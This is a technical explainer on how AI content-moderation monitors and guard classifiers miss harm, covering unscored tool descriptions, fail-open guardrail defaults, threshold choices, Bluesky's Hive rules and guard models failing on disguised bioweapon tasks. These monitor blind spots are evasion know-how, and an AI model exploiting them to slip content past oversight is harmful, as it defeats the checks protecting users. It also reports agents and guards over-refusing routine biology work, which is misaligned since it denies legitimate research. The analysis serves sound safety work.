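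A monitor category that draws on several labels needs this check for each one. For example, GovTech's mapping combines OpenAI's labels for sexual content and for sexual content involving minors into one category. For an image, only the first label produces a real score. If the monitor keeps only the higher score, the row will look fully supported.

The gap in image coverage for sexual content involving minors is deliberate. OpenAI tells customers not to send suspected abuse images to the general moderation service. Customers can request ordinary moderation scores together with a model's reply, but the separate child-safety classifier needs its own request. A monitor that uses only the combined request will therefore never have a real score for this label on an image.

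### Content that the service never receives

The list of input types helps only with content that reaches the service in a format it can process. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists audio and video as unsupported. If a user leaves a voice message and the team doesn't transcribe it, the service has nothing to score, so any values in the ten rows for that message come from the monitor's own code.

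Assistants that use tools have a less obvious gap. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a calendar or a search engine, and its developer gives the model a description of what it does. OpenAI moderates the arguments that the model passes to a tool and the tool's output, if they appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name, its description or the schema that defines its inputs. If an outside developer put a hateful passage in a tool description, the model would receive the passage but the moderation service wouldn't score it. The applied input types for the conversation could still include "text", because the list doesn't distinguish one piece of text from another.

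Timing can also leave zeros in a record. When an assistant shows its reply word by word, as many do, OpenAI provides the moderation scores only after the reply is complete. A monitor that creates its record before then has no scores yet. If the record starts with zeros, a later update has to replace them, and a user who closes the window halfway through the reply might prevent that update.

### Failed checks that count as safe

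Sometimes the classifier supports the category and the input, but the check fails because of a network fault or a wrong setting. When a customer requests moderation together with a model's reply, OpenAI can return an error object in place of the scores. The code examples in the guide check for this object first and stop the program if they find it. This is a good design because an error object looks nothing like a low score, but it fails if the customer's code catches the error and continues with every score set to zero.

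OpenAI's Guardrails library adds safety checks to a program that calls OpenAI's models. Each check returns a true-or-false value called `tripwire_triggered`. By default, the program continues if a check cannot run, for example because the configuration contains an invalid model name. OpenAI's *Quickstart* page explains that the value is then false, the same as for a harmless message. A typo in the model name could therefore make every check fail, and a monitor that counted tripwires would record no harm. The result also includes a second field, `execution_failed`, which is true if the check didn't run properly. Customers can also choose a strict mode in which a failed check raises an error.

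There is a reasonable argument for the default, which OpenAI calls "Fail-Safe Mode". A team may not want its homework assistant to stop working whenever a moderation service is down for a few minutes, particularly if nearly all its traffic is harmless. In Drupal, a system for building websites, the *Moderation Guardrail* instead stops the request if the site has no moderation model or the chosen provider doesn't support moderation. That protects users from unchecked content, but a wrong setting could take the whole assistant offline.

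Software that blocks content has to choose one of these, because it must either let a message through or stop it. But a team that lets a message through can still note in the monitor's record that no check took place.

Other open-source projects document similar behaviour. Koog, a framework for building AI agents, can convert moderation results from Spring AI into its own format. If the Spring AI result is empty, Koog returns a result marked as not harmful, with no categories. The conversion also covers only 11 categories, so it leaves out at least three of the 14 in Spring AI's Mistral example.

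Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, has a test that passes with a score of 1 if a guardrail did not flag a message. The test gives the same result if the application's response contains no guardrail data at all, and Promptfoo's *Guardrails* page warns that a pass "does not prove that a guardrail ran". An earlier version handled this better. In DagsHub's copy of its test code, *guardrails.test.ts*, a response without guardrail data also passes, but with a score of 0 and the reason "Guardrail was not applied".

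Promptfoo also advises developers who connect their own systems to return an error for timeouts, partial checks and filter errors, and to track these cases as indeterminate. Converting them to "not flagged" creates a false pass. The tool's reverse test, which requires a flag on a known attack, does fail when the guardrail data is missing. A team that tests only with harmless messages would therefore see only passes from a guardrail that never ran. Running the reverse test on a single known attack would reveal the fault.

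Guardrail code from the software company Pydantic can allow content that a classifier has labeled harmful. A check is supposed to return True to allow content or False to block it. For now, the software also accepts other values and interprets them by Python's usual rules, under which any non-empty text counts as true. If a developer plugs in a classifier that returns the word "unsafe", the content goes through, as Pydantic warns in its documentation. By the same rules, a harm score of 0.97 would allow a message and a score of 0 would block it. The software issues a warning when a check returns a value other than True or False, and a future release will raise an error.

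### Leaving the score empty

A common format for results from different guards doesn't need to fill gaps with numbers. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is an open-source Python library that gives many guards the same interface. Its *Types* page defines a result with one required verdict, "valid" or not, and an overall score that can be `None`. Each category's score, severity and true-or-false verdict can also be `None`.

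The library also records which guards can produce a score, so a team can check before it builds a dashboard. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* page explains that each guard declares the form of its output, such as a yes-or-no verdict, a list of categories or a numerical score. If a guard declares neither a score nor a rating against a rubric, its overall score is always `None`. Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* page, for example, explains that WildGuard's score is empty because it gives yes-or-no answers about whether a request or response is harmful.

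WildGuard is a language model, so it can also produce an answer that the library cannot parse. The library then marks the message as not valid and adds the note `parse_failure`. The failed check does not count as safe. Without the note, the team could mistake a batch of unreadable answers for a sudden rise in harmful messages.

Any monitor that uses any-guardrail can reintroduce default zeros in its own code. To avoid the comparison error described earlier, Python programmers often write `result.score or 0.0`, which converts an empty score (`None`) to 0.

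For Llama Guard 3, the library returns only the categories that a message violates. Privacy can be missing from that list because Llama Guard didn't apply its privacy label, but manipulation is always missing because Llama Guard has no label for it. The monitor therefore needs Llama Guard's full list of labels to mark privacy "not flagged" and leave manipulation empty.

For OpenAI's service, the library's format has no dedicated field for the applied input types. This causes no trouble now, because Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* page describes a connection that accepts only text, and all 13 labels support text. If a later version accepted images, a monitor would have to check the `raw` field, where the library keeps OpenAI's complete response, to find out which of the 13 scores were judgements.

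## Rules and thresholds that turn scores into flags

The monitor's rules determine which classifier scores lead to a flag. Each rule names one or more of the classifier's outputs, sets a threshold for each and combines the results. The invented monitor uses just one label and a threshold of 0.5 for each supported category. A team whose classifier returns dozens of scores has more to decide, and its rules can fail to flag a harm that the classifier detected.

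The rule for combining scores affects both how many violations are caught and how many harmless messages are flagged. Suppose two outputs both relate to violence, and each passes its threshold for 60% of violent messages and 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, a rule that flags a message when either output passes its threshold catches 84% of the violent messages and flags about 2% of the harmless ones. A rule that requires both to pass catches 36% and flags 0.01%. With 500,000 harmless messages a day, the first rule raises about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 50. Real outputs often make the same mistakes, so the difference between the rules would usually be smaller.

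Many thresholds start as a vendor's suggestion. Hive, which sells image and text classifiers, recommends on its *Visual Moderation* page that customers start with a threshold of 0.9 for images and test thresholds on their own data. Hive's text model returns a severity level from 0 (benign) to 3, and only level 3 triggers moderation by default, according to *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications*. A team that keeps this default gets no flags for text at levels 1 and 2, although the classifier rated it as worse than benign.

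### From 128 scores to five categories

Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025, is an unusually well-documented example. It publishes a log of its moderation decisions, and in 2024 it released the code for its rules. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used both to audit the system. Bluesky confirms in its transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026) that it sends every image and video to Hive and matches the results to its own categories.

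Hive scores an image against 128 labels in 54 groups called heads, and the scores within each head add up to 1. The gun head, for example, has labels for a gun in someone's hand, a gun elsewhere, an animated gun and no gun. Each head works separately, so Hive warns that an image with a high score for "no gun" can still be harmful, for example if it shows a corpse.

Bluesky's rule engine, Automod, turns these scores into flags for five categories: porn, sexual, nudity, graphic media and self-harm. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers a self-harm flag, and a sexual activity score of at least 0.90 triggers a porn flag. For sexual images, the rules check for porn first, then "sexual", then nudity. If the checks stop at the first match, Bluesky's total for nudity excludes every nude image flagged as porn.

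Singh and colleagues report that Automod uses 16 labels from 10 heads. Their table lists 14 labels, which come from 14 different heads in Hive's documentation, so 10 is probably too low. On either count, most of Hive's output is unused by the rules. Often this doesn't reduce coverage, because many of the unused labels are negative ones like "no gun", and others detect things Bluesky has no category for, such as cigarettes and QR codes.

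Some unused labels, however, relate to a Bluesky category. Hive has labels for Nazi and Ku Klux Klan symbols, and Bluesky has a category for intolerance, meaning discrimination against protected groups. None of the 14 listed labels covers these symbols, and human moderators apply the intolerance category. Leaving the decision to people is understandable, since a museum's photograph and a recruitment poster can show the same flag. But a high score could still send the picture to a moderator before any user reports it.

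### How much harm Bluesky flags

To measure precision, Singh and colleagues took 1,000 flagged posts, spread evenly across nine categories. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts overall, with 90.3% agreement in the five automated categories and 75.5% in the four that rely more on people. "Rude" had the lowest precision, 50.9%, partly because the judges saw replies without the posts they answered.

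The even spread makes Bluesky's overall precision look worse than it is. All 111 porn flags in the sample were correct, and porn accounts for about 7.4 million of the 10.7 million flags in the study's data. Weighting each category's precision by its number of flags gives an overall precision of about 95%.

To measure recall, the researchers judged another 1,000 posts, drawn at random from the 1.14 billion they had collected between March and December 2025. They found 27 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky had flagged 6:

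| Kind of category | Unsafe posts | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Manual | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 27 | 6 | 22.2% |

These percentages are rough because there are so few unsafe posts. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 31% to 83%. The precision and recall figures also don't account for category, so an unsafe post flagged under the wrong category still counts as correct.

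Moderators miss posts in the manual categories because they mostly review what somebody reports, and users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025. The median delay before a "rude" flag was 8.4 days, compared with a few seconds for porn. If a post has no flag for threats, most likely no moderator has looked at it. On a dashboard, that missing flag would be more like a default zero than a low score from a classifier.

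### Near misses and unused scores

The four misses in the automated categories were too few to explain anything, so Singh and colleagues looked for more. For each of 336 flagged posts with a single image, they searched 40 million posts for the most similar one that Bluesky had not flagged. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts similar posts into similar lists of numbers. Then they ran both sets through Hive and the published rules.

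The rules flagged 311 of the 336 original posts (92.6%), so they are a good but imperfect copy of the live system. They also flagged 47 of the lookalikes. Two people checked the other 289 and judged 36 to be unsafe. The figure of 36 out of 336 is not Bluesky's miss rate for unsafe posts, because the researchers chose only lookalikes that Bluesky had not flagged, and most of them were harmless.

In 22 of them, a label that Automod uses scored at least 0.55 but stayed below its threshold. Singh and colleagues call these close misses, but the term fits only some labels. For the two underwear labels, which have a threshold of 0.98, the median miss fell short by 0.07 or 0.08. For self-harm the median gap was 0.21, so a typical missed image scored about 0.75. Lowering all thresholds to Hive's suggested 0.9 would catch around half of the underwear misses but not the typical self-harm miss.

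A threshold of 0.7 would catch that image too, but the study doesn't measure how many harmless pictures that threshold would flag. Bluesky has reason to be careful, because it says users upload about half a million posts with images or video every day, and an error rate of 1% could affect up to 5,000 of them.

In the other 14 posts, no label that Automod uses scored near its threshold, but at least one unused label scored 0.80 or more. The invented monitor has the opposite problem with privacy, a category that its classifier cannot score. An unused score is harder to notice because it has no row on the dashboard, whereas an unsupported category has one that somebody might question. An unused score is easier to fix, though, because the team only needs to add a rule, which it can also apply to old posts if it has stored the raw scores.

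It is debatable whether all 14 posts should have been flagged. All of them scored highly on Hive's "general_suggestive" label, with a median of 0.979, and seven also scored highly for cleavage. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation* page on sexual content, the suggestive label covers shirtless men and people in swimwear, but also masturbation without visible genitals. Bluesky's "sexual" category is for sexual images without nudity, so some of these pictures belong there. But a rule based on the suggestive label alone would put warnings on ordinary beach photographs. The team could exclude images that score highly for swimwear or bare chests, which Hive scores separately, but the rule would then miss sexual pictures of people in swimwear.

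Singh and colleagues also cannot be sure that Bluesky still uses the rules it published in 2024. One public copy of the code, *fork of indigo with slightly nicer lexgen*, contains a rule that skips every file that isn't an image. Bluesky's log has nearly two million porn flags on videos, so the live system must do more than apply this rule.

The same code can withhold a flag even after a score passes its threshold. If the profile of an account less than two days old meets the rule for "sexual", the code sends moderators a report instead of applying the flag. A dashboard that counted only flags would leave these profiles out.

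### What to do with "controversial"

Some classifiers return a verdict that doesn't fit a yes-or-no flag. Qwen3Guard, the guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on context or when applications differ on whether it is harmful. The model has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

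Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, measured the effect on a benchmark of about 79,000 prompts:

| | Controversial counts as safe | Controversial counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| F1 | 61.33% | 75.63% |

The same model would rank tenth of 14 by recall under the first rule and first under the second. These rates imply that about 89% of the prompts the model called unsafe were harmful, compared with 53% of those it called controversial and 26% of those it called safe. Treating all controversial prompts as safe misses about 16,000 harmful prompts, while treating them as unsafe adds about 14,000 false alarms.

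The false alarms would be a bigger problem where harm is rare. The strict rule flagged 46% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, and the loose rule flagged 7%. These prompts all came from a collection made for studying toxic text, so ordinary messages would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, a team cannot assume that the benchmark's precision of 69% will hold on its own platform.

Harsh and colleagues prefer the strict rule because a production system must either block content or allow it. A filter has to make that choice, but a monitor can report the third verdict, "controversial", as a separate count. Reviewers could then check a sample of those messages to estimate how many are harmful on their platform.

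A developer can make this choice by accident when converting labels to numbers. Suppose a developer connects Qwen3Guard to the invented monitor and converts safe to 0, controversial to 0.5 and unsafe to 1. The monitor flags scores above 0.5, so it treats every controversial message as safe. If the code used `>=` instead of `>`, it would treat them all as unsafe, and recall on the benchmark would rise by 37 points.

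The "controversial" label also involved less human judgement than its name suggests. The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other. Where the two disagreed about an example, the team labelled it controversial. The label therefore marks content near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which people may or may not argue about.

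Neither mode is best on every benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, the largest version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 score of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On the first version of Nvidia's Aegis test set, it scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0% over seven English prompt benchmarks, but this uses the better mode for each benchmark. A team that has to choose one mode in advance should expect about 86%, the average for either mode on its own, which is slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0%.

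*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system, criticizes Qwen3Guard's two built-in modes because they don't let customers set a different policy for each category. But Qwen3Guard also names a category alongside its verdict, so a monitor's own rules could count controversial messages as unsafe for self-harm and safe for political topics. *OpenGuardrails* also objects that a verdict in words leaves no score to compare with a threshold. A team that runs the model itself can calculate a score from the raw values behind the words "safe" and "unsafe", as *FlexGuard* (2026) does for several guard models.

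Even a carefully chosen threshold may not adapt a model to a different policy. *FlexGuard* tested guard models against strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm and chose a new threshold for each. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose definition than under the strict one. Part of the drop may be because F1 tends to fall when fewer examples count as harmful.

### A strictness setting with little effect

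Twitch, a live-streaming platform, has a chat moderation tool called AutoMod, which is unrelated to Bluesky's Automod. Streamers can set the strictness of each of its filters from 0 to 4. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments from four hate-speech datasets to private test channels. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments.

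The researchers also tested four filters separately, each on hateful comments of the kind it should catch:

| Filter | Recall | Comments that never reached the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Misogyny | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 17.5% | 54.8% |

The last column counts comments that appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's reports. Shukla and colleagues suspect that a blocklist of slurs removes them earlier. For sex, sexuality and gender, more than half of the comments disappeared this way, so the 17.5% recall cannot include them. Twitch as a whole probably stops much more of this hate than the filter's recall suggests. Anyone measuring one stage of a system needs to know what earlier stages have removed.

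Once a filter was on, raising its level improved performance by only about 1.1%. This may be because about 90% of the missed comments contained no profanity. When the researchers took 110 missed comments without slurs and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups, AutoMod caught all 110. A stricter setting can catch harmful messages that score a little too low, like some of Bluesky's near misses, but it helps much less with messages in which the classifier detects almost nothing wrong.

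AutoMod's strictest setting increased false alarms. Shukla and colleagues generated harmless sentences that used sensitive words in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them at the middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A streamer who chose the strictest setting to catch more hate would mostly have blocked more of these harmless sentences.

### When the vendor updates the model

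A threshold that works well can stop working when the classifier changes. OpenAI's warning that custom policies may need recalibration applies even if the new model is just as good at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose the new version of the invented classifier returns the square of every old score:

s_new = s_old²

The ranking of the messages stays the same, but a message that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.36, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Only messages that used to score above 0.71 are now flagged.

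In the earlier example, the monitor caught 30 of 40 harassing messages in a day. If 12 of those 30 had old scores between 0.5 and 0.71, the monitor now catches 18, and its recall drops from 75% to 45%. The dashboard shows fewer harassment flags, which a manager could easily mistake for better behavior by users. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore exactly the old flags. A real update would rarely change scores so predictably, so the team would have to find the new threshold by testing.

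Using the vendor's own verdicts can reduce this risk. OpenAI recommends using its overall flag for a first decision, and it can adjust the cut-offs behind its true-or-false results whenever it updates the model. But the team then can't control the balance between recall and precision, and a changed cut-off could still alter the monthly totals.

Hive offers one version of its image service for developers and another for large customers, and tells customers that both return the same labels and scores, so their thresholds can stay the same. But when Singh and colleagues used the developer version, Bluesky's published rules failed to flag 25 of the 336 posts that Bluesky had flagged. They suggest that the two versions may differ slightly. Bluesky may also have changed its rules since 2024, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

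An update can also add labels. Hive used to divide adult images into two broad groups, explicit and suggestive, and later added narrower labels such as "undressed". Bluesky's published rules include "undressed", but any label Hive adds in future will have no effect on Bluesky's flags until somebody writes a rule for it.

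## Categories a model can name but not detect

A monitor can have the right label, a correct mapping and a sensible threshold for a category and still miss most of the harm, because the model cannot recognise it. In this case, s is 1 in the recall formula for partial matches, but r_in is low. Comparing the label's definition with the category's will not reveal the problem, because the two match.

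### Where a category name comes from

Llama Guard generates its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, like any language model. After "unsafe", it generates the category code that its training makes most likely for that conversation. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the categories of such guards as "baked into the model weights". Llama Guard 4 can output any of its 14 codes, and its answer looks the same whether its training included thousands of good examples of that harm or almost none.

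With a policy-conditioned classifier, the list of categories has no limit. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find fake reviews. To add a category, a developer writes a policy and passes it to the model as the system message. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page describes a wrapper that also tells the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. Shieldstral needs only a yes-or-no question, and Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, recommends sending one question per policy.

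Neither format has an option for "cannot tell". Shieldstral's score compares the raw values for "yes" and "no", so any question produces a number. A team could ask whether a message's writer is left-handed and get a score that looks as precise as the one for violence. If neither "yes" nor "no" is among the model's 20 most likely answers, one version of Mistral's sample code gives both the same default value. The score is then exactly 0.5, and the code doesn't flag the content because it flags only scores above 0.5. The other version would divide zero by zero and stop with an error, which wouldn't be mistaken for a safe result.

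In *Shieldstral*, Mistral's researchers tested the base model, before any safety training, on questions from a taxonomy of 52 categories. The model never predicted a violation, so its recall was 0%. A monitor built on that model would have listed 52 supported categories and returned a model verdict for each, but it would have detected no violations.

The hypothetical monitor's team could write questions for privacy, election misinformation, manipulation and code-interpreter abuse in an afternoon. Model scores would then replace the default zeros on the dashboard. The four categories would now count as supported, but they would still be untested.

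### Six guards on biology tasks

Days after Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026, the biotech software company LatchBio tested it and five other guards on requests that could help someone cause harm with dangerous organisms or toxins. LatchBio reported the results in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. The tasks came from a benchmark for AI agents that the company had helped build, described in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks for it, of which 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard and 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research.

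LatchBio used 33 of the concerning tasks and 40 of the routine ones. It put any attached data directly into the prompt, ran each guard three times on each task and took the majority verdict. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy that classed general, educational and defensive work as safe. The other four guards used their own taxonomies.

Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of concerning tasks, 76%, but it also refused 55% of the routine ones. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that 21-point difference runs from about 0 to 42 points, so the guard may hardly have distinguished between the two groups.

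Llama Guard 4's category codes were much worse than its verdicts. According to LatchBio, it was the only one of the six whose taxonomy names biological weapons, which it lists under indiscriminate weapons. Anyone writing a mapping would reasonably treat that label as a good match for biological weapons. But the label fired 34 times on legitimate work and 3 times on real threats, so 8% of its flags were correct. LatchBio seems to be counting single runs, because the guard refused only 22 routine tasks by majority vote. If so, the label fired in about 3% of the 99 runs on concerning tasks.

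Llama Guard flagged most of the threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse". LatchBio suspects that it was reacting to code or data in the prompt. Llama Guard's detection recall (the share of threats flagged under any category) was far higher than its attribution recall (the share flagged under the right one). A filter that blocks every prompt flagged as unsafe would still have stopped those requests. On a dashboard, however, the weapons row would consist mostly of legitimate research, and the threats would appear under code interpreter abuse, a category that a different team might handle or that the operator had marked "not applicable" because its assistant cannot run code.

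The written policy did not help gpt-oss-safeguard much. The model flagged 8 of the 33 concerning tasks and 11 of the 40 routine ones, a slightly lower rate for the concerning tasks. It had not overlooked the policy, since its written reasoning cited it explicitly in 72% to 82% of trials. But in 84% of the trials on concerning tasks, it concluded that the request was legitimate. It applied the right rule but failed to recognise what the rule was about, so a clearer policy might not have changed the outcome.

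Shieldstral gave the concerning tasks an average score of 0.005 and the routine tasks 0.072. LatchBio also reports an AUC of 0.41, which is the probability that a randomly chosen concerning task scores higher than a randomly chosen routine one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. With 33 and 40 tasks in the two groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. Shieldstral may therefore have been no worse than chance, but it was clearly not a useful detector. Moving the threshold can correct for scores that are all too low, but it would not help here because Shieldstral tended to rank routine tasks above concerning ones.

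WildGuard sometimes failed to give a verdict. When given long stretches of raw biological data, it repeated a phrase over and over or made up data. A monitor would have to record those cases as failed checks.

### Were the tasks a fair test?

LatchBio concedes that some of the guards were not trained for these tasks, since many were trained on weapons of mass destruction in general rather than on biological reasoning. But it argues that training should cover such tasks because biological weapons are a central concern for many AI companies, and that developers should test safety classifiers on every kind of threat.

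LatchBio understates the objection. Wintermute and colleagues designed the concerning tasks so that the plain text would not reveal the hazard. Finding it takes extended reasoning, work on the data or specialised tools, and these guards had no tools. Some of the prompts were also very long, and Mistral warns in its model card that very long documents can make Shieldstral less reliable. OpenAI states in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that gpt-oss-safeguard's training included no additional biological data.

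Full AI agents with access to the data files also found the tasks difficult. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the concerning tasks and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones. Combinations that refused more concerning tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals mostly follow the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. Most refusals came from filters that the providers run separately from the model. A small guard that reads the same words is unlikely to do better.

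These points explain the low scores, but they don't give the monitor any coverage. Its owner needs to know what the guards actually detect, while LatchBio's reply is about what they should detect and the objection is about what their developers prepared them for. If a guard has never learned to find concealed biological hazards, a row called "biological weapons" will mislead readers into thinking the monitor covers them, no matter how well the label's definition fits.

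The objection does limit the result, because LatchBio did not test openly worded requests, and guards may handle those well. Mistral's researchers included a "WMDs" category in their test, with examples that a language model had rewritten to exhibit the harm. Shieldstral had an F1 of 93.6% on that category, and gpt-oss-safeguard had 96.6%. Both models are very good at detecting one kind of weapons content and close to useless on another, and a monitor would report both kinds under the same name.

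In its own products, OpenAI supplements its written biology policy with small trained classifiers. These are tuned for high recall and first pick out biology content, which a reasoning model then checks against a detailed taxonomy.

### Tests on new categories

Developers usually train and test a guard on the same taxonomy, as *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes of the Llama Guard family, among others. High scores on such tests don't show how well the guard handles a new category that a customer writes. Several tests from 2026 measure this directly, and the best results are encouraging.

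For the Shieldstral test, Mistral's researchers drew up the 52 categories separately from the 73 used in training, with different names and boundaries, and used different language models to write the final test examples. They built the examples in pairs. For the question about physical violence, one text describes physical violence and the other describes a kidnapping, so a guard that output "yes" for any harmful text would misclassify the second. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1%.

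Three of the invented monitor's four unsupported categories have close counterparts in this test:

| Test category | gpt-oss-safeguard F1 | Shieldstral F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doxxing (exposing someone's private details) | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| Election misinformation | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Psychological manipulation | 87.0% | 87.3% |

These are good reasons to try a written policy for all three. Code-interpreter abuse is missing because Mistral's researchers left out its group, which they say other benchmarks cover. A model with a high overall score can also do poorly on one category. gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of only 67.6% on defamation, against 91.9% for Shieldstral.

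The 52 categories mostly divide familiar harms in new ways. *Shieldstral* counts loose counterparts in the training taxonomy for 10 of the 12 groups these categories belong to. Even drug crimes, which have no group of their own in that taxonomy, fall under its group for criminal activity. The test therefore shows that a guard can follow a new boundary between known harms, but it provides little evidence of whether a guard can detect a harm unlike any in its training.

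The model also needed specific training to follow new boundaries. Trained only on public datasets, it caught 46.0% of the violations in a validation set built on the same 52 categories. Adding about 4.4 million generated examples, which taught it to tell similar categories apart, raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision from 90.8% to 75.9%. Both versions accepted the same questions, so a developer could not have distinguished them by looking only at the interface.

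Kazemi Rad and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, set aside 20 categories before they generated any training policies for their own guard, AdaGuard. On these categories, the F1 scores were:

| Model | F1 on the reserved categories |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B), a general-purpose model | 88.8% |
| AdaGuard, depending on how much it reasons | 86.6% to 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning effort | 86.7% |
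| gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning effort | 77.7% |
| WildGuard, fixed labels | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, fixed labels | 73.7% |

At their best settings, the models that read a policy beat the two fixed-label guards by at least nine points. Gemma ranked first, which suggests that much of the ability to apply a new policy comes from general language skills rather than guard training. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and gpt-oss-safeguard lost nine points at its highest reasoning setting.

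The reserved categories come from the same public safety datasets as the training categories, so the two sets are probably similar. The scores also measure only whether a guard flagged an example under any of the policies it received, not whether it chose the right one. F1 can overstate the performance of a guard that flags too much. If 60% of the examples were violations, a guard that flagged every example would get an F1 of 75%, about the same as the two fixed-label guards.

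Results vary widely between benchmarks. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a different guard with the same name, which judges the behaviour of AI agents against a customer's rules. Its 4B version was 89.30% accurate on one benchmark and 71.82% on another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a small guard's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark from the same field as the policies, but barely changed its scores on two others.

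### When only the rule decides

In most of these tests, a guard can get many answers right by flagging whatever looks harmful. The Chinese company Ant Group designed a test that makes this harder. In *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026), each example comes with a short list of active rules, and the correct verdict depends on that list. In two of the test's four parts, only a newly written rule covers the content. One part uses content that the usual safety rules would also prohibit, and the other uses content that they would allow. With 500 examples in each part, the models caught the following shares:

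| Model | Usually prohibited content | Usually allowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a general model | 64.8% | 51.8% |
| SingGuard, slow mode | 75.8% | 57.0% |

The second column is the closest published equivalent to adding a truly new category to a monitor. Even SingGuard, whose training included many invented rules, missed 43% of the violations. All three models did 13 to 19 points better when the content already looked harmful. SingGuard also wrongly flagged 28% of the usually prohibited content that no active rule covered. The SingGuard Team warns that putting a new policy in the prompt "does not guarantee" that a model will adapt its judgement.

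*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested the reverse change. It took examples that violated a policy and removed only the rules each example broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read written policies, gave that verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64% of cases without extended reasoning and 82% with it. The 64% may overstate the non-reasoning version's ability to follow the policy change, because that version had an F1 of only 26.9% with the full policy and may have answered "safe" too often. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the content. Still, DynaGuard's result suggests that many of its flags did not depend on the rules that were removed.

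When Li and colleagues removed DynaGuard's entire list of rules, its F1 fell from 56.6% to below 6% because it labeled almost everything safe. DynaGuard seems to have needed some list of rules before it would flag anything, but it doesn't seem to have tied each flag to a particular rule. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%, although order doesn't change what a policy prohibits.

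A monitor that sends all its policies in one prompt needs every verdict to be right, not just the overall one. OpenAI's technical report tests this by giving gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if every verdict is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown. If a model were right 92.5% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, it would get all ten right for about 46% of texts. Mistral advises asking about one policy at a time, which would keep the invented monitor's ten categories from interfering with one another but would take ten requests per message.

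## Measuring recall for each category

A team can calculate recall separately for each category on the monitor's list. For a category c, let TP_c be the number of harmful examples the monitor flags and FN_c the number it misses. Recall for the category is

R_c = TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c).

The denominator is the number of positives, meaning examples of that harm in the test set. Recall can change a great deal depending on which texts count as positives. Harsh and colleagues took most of their prompts from a collection that came with toxicity scores, and they treated a prompt as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. Qwen3Guard's recall on the whole benchmark was 84.0%. With the same model answers, it would have been 71.2% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 92.3% at 0.7. The higher cut-off removes milder texts from the denominator, and the model misses those most often.

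Some published tables give F1 for each category, which can be much higher than recall. If a test set contains only harmful examples, no flag can be wrong, so precision is 100% and F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. One part of the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues contains only harmful examples, and on it gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 53.3% with a recall of 36.3%.

### Zero divided by zero

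The invented monitor never flags privacy violations, so its recall on a test set with 15 of them is 0/15, or 0. On a test set with none, its recall is 0/0, which is undefined. An excellent classifier for a supported category would also get 0/0 if the test set had no examples of that category.

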